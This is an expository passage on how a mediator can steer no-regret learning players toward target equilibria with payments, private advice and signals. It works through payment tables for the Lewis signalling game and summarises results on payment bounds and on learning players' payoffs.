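Zhang and colleagues prove that an outsider, whom they call a mediator, can steer players by observing the game and paying them according to what they do. They assume only that the players' average regret, with the payments included in their earnings, tends to zero. The target must be an equilibrium.

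Their rule for a game with one simultaneous move pays a small bonus, α, for following the target. It also compensates anyone who follows the target while somebody else doesn't. The idea carries over to the Lewis game, where a success is worth 1. Suppose the outsider has chosen one perfect code and pays as follows after each round:

| What happened in the round | Payment to the sender | Payment to the receiver |
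|---|---|---|
| Both followed the code | α | α |
| Only the sender followed it | 1 + α | 0 |
| Only the receiver followed it | 0 | 1 + α |
| Neither followed it | 0 | 0 |

If both players follow the code, each earns 1 for the success plus α. If only one does, the pair fails, but the player who followed it still receives 1 + α. Following the code therefore earns 1 + α whatever the partner does, while departing from it earns at most 1.

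Let *r* be a player's average regret per round. Every departure costs the player at least α, so it can depart in at most a share *r*/α of rounds. The outsider pays each player α in ordinary rounds and an extra 1 only when the partner departs, so the average payment is at most

α + *r*/α.

This is smallest when α = √*r*. If regret per round is 1/√*T* after *T* rounds, as it is for many standard methods, the guarantees are:

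| Rounds | Bonus α | Each player departs in at most | Average payment to each player is at most | Total payment to each player is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% of rounds | 0.2 | 2,000 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 1% of rounds | 0.02 | 2 million |

The average payment can shrink because, once the partner follows the code, a player would follow it without being paid. The outsider promises large compensation but rarely has to pay it. The total still grows, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total is enough in every game. Their counterexample is a pair that keeps returning to a poor equilibrium. Each time the outsider makes it worth leaving, the pair collects more than half a point, so a budget of *B* runs out after fewer than 2*B* departures. The pair then returns to the poor equilibrium for good, and its average regret still tends to zero.

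The Lewis game is easy to steer because each player moves once per round and the outsider sees every move. In games with several stages, an outsider who sees only the moves players made, and not what they would have done in situations that never arose, may need to offer larger payments as the game gets longer. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed cap on the payment per round works for all such games. In simulations of games with payoffs between 0 and 1, though, a cap of 8 or less was usually enough to steer learners to the exact target. The games included Kuhn poker, a tiny card game in which a player's bets can reveal a hidden card.

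### Targets that need advice or permanent payment

Steering players to an equilibrium in which they randomise is harder. Zhang and colleagues prove that payments which vanish on average cannot always do this, so they let the mediator also give private advice. The mediator picks an action at random, recommends it to a player, and pays the player for following it under the same kind of rule. The mediator can then steer players to a much larger set of patterns. Zhao's uninformative signal did something similar for people taking turns, although everyone could see it and nobody was paid for following it.

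An outsider who wants to hold the pair in a pattern that is not an equilibrium has to keep paying for as long as the game lasts. In the game from Huttegger and colleagues in which the sender always wants the act "high", the sender gains 0.12 on average by lying to a trusting receiver, so keeping the sender honest would cost the outsider at least that much per round.

Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025), in *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, prove a general version of this point for an outsider who uses both signals and payments. The outsider knows whether the state is good or bad and sends a public signal about it, and two players then decide whether to invest. Signals cannot bring the players to every target, either alone or combined with payments whose average per round shrinks to zero.

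Informative signals can raise the payments an outsider must make to steer the players into a chosen pattern. Suppose the two states are equally likely and, when both players invest, each earns 2 in the good state and loses 3 in the bad one, while not investing earns nothing. If the signals are uninformative, an outsider who wants both to invest every time must pay each player at least 0.5 per round to cover the average loss. If the signals reveal the state, each player needs no payment in good rounds but at least 3 in bad ones, which averages 1.5 per round.

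### What the outsider has to know

In Zhang and colleagues' basic method, the outsider knows the game, the target and a limit on the players' regret, but not their learning rules. In the Lewis example, knowing the value of a success and seeing each round's state, signal and act would be enough. One of their extensions finds the best target while steering, but converges more slowly.

According to *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), an outsider can also use payments to learn the payoffs of any players with vanishing regret, whereas someone who can influence a learner only through their own moves in the game generally can't. Suppose a player prefers act 2 to act 1 by an unknown amount between 0 and 1. The outsider offers 0.5 for act 1. If the player switches, the amount is below 0.5, and the outsider next offers 0.25. If not, the outsider next offers 0.75. Ten such offers locate the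 amount to within about 0.001, but each must last long enough for the player to respond.

Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, combine this kind of search with steering. Their outsider doesn't know the players' payoffs and sees only the outcome of each round. They prove that, with high probability, the share of play off the target shrinks roughly like *T*^(−1/4) and the average payment like *T*^(−1/8), where *T* is the number of rounds. Cutting the guaranteed share to a tenth therefore takes about 10,000 times as many rounds, and doing the same for the guaranteed payment takes about 100 million times as many. The proof requires players to keep a separate memory for each label the outsider shows them and to start afresh when the label is new. Programs can do this easily, but people may not. They tested the method on a stag hunt and on Kuhn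 poker, not on people.

An outsider can also save time by combining payments with a round of signals before the repeated game, which Yorulmaz and colleagues use to get players to start out favouring the target. With two actions and 95% confidence, their formula gives a limit on departures that is about 28% lower for players who start with a 90% chance of choosing the best action than for players who start at 50%. As the game goes on, the limit shrinks at the same rate in both cases.
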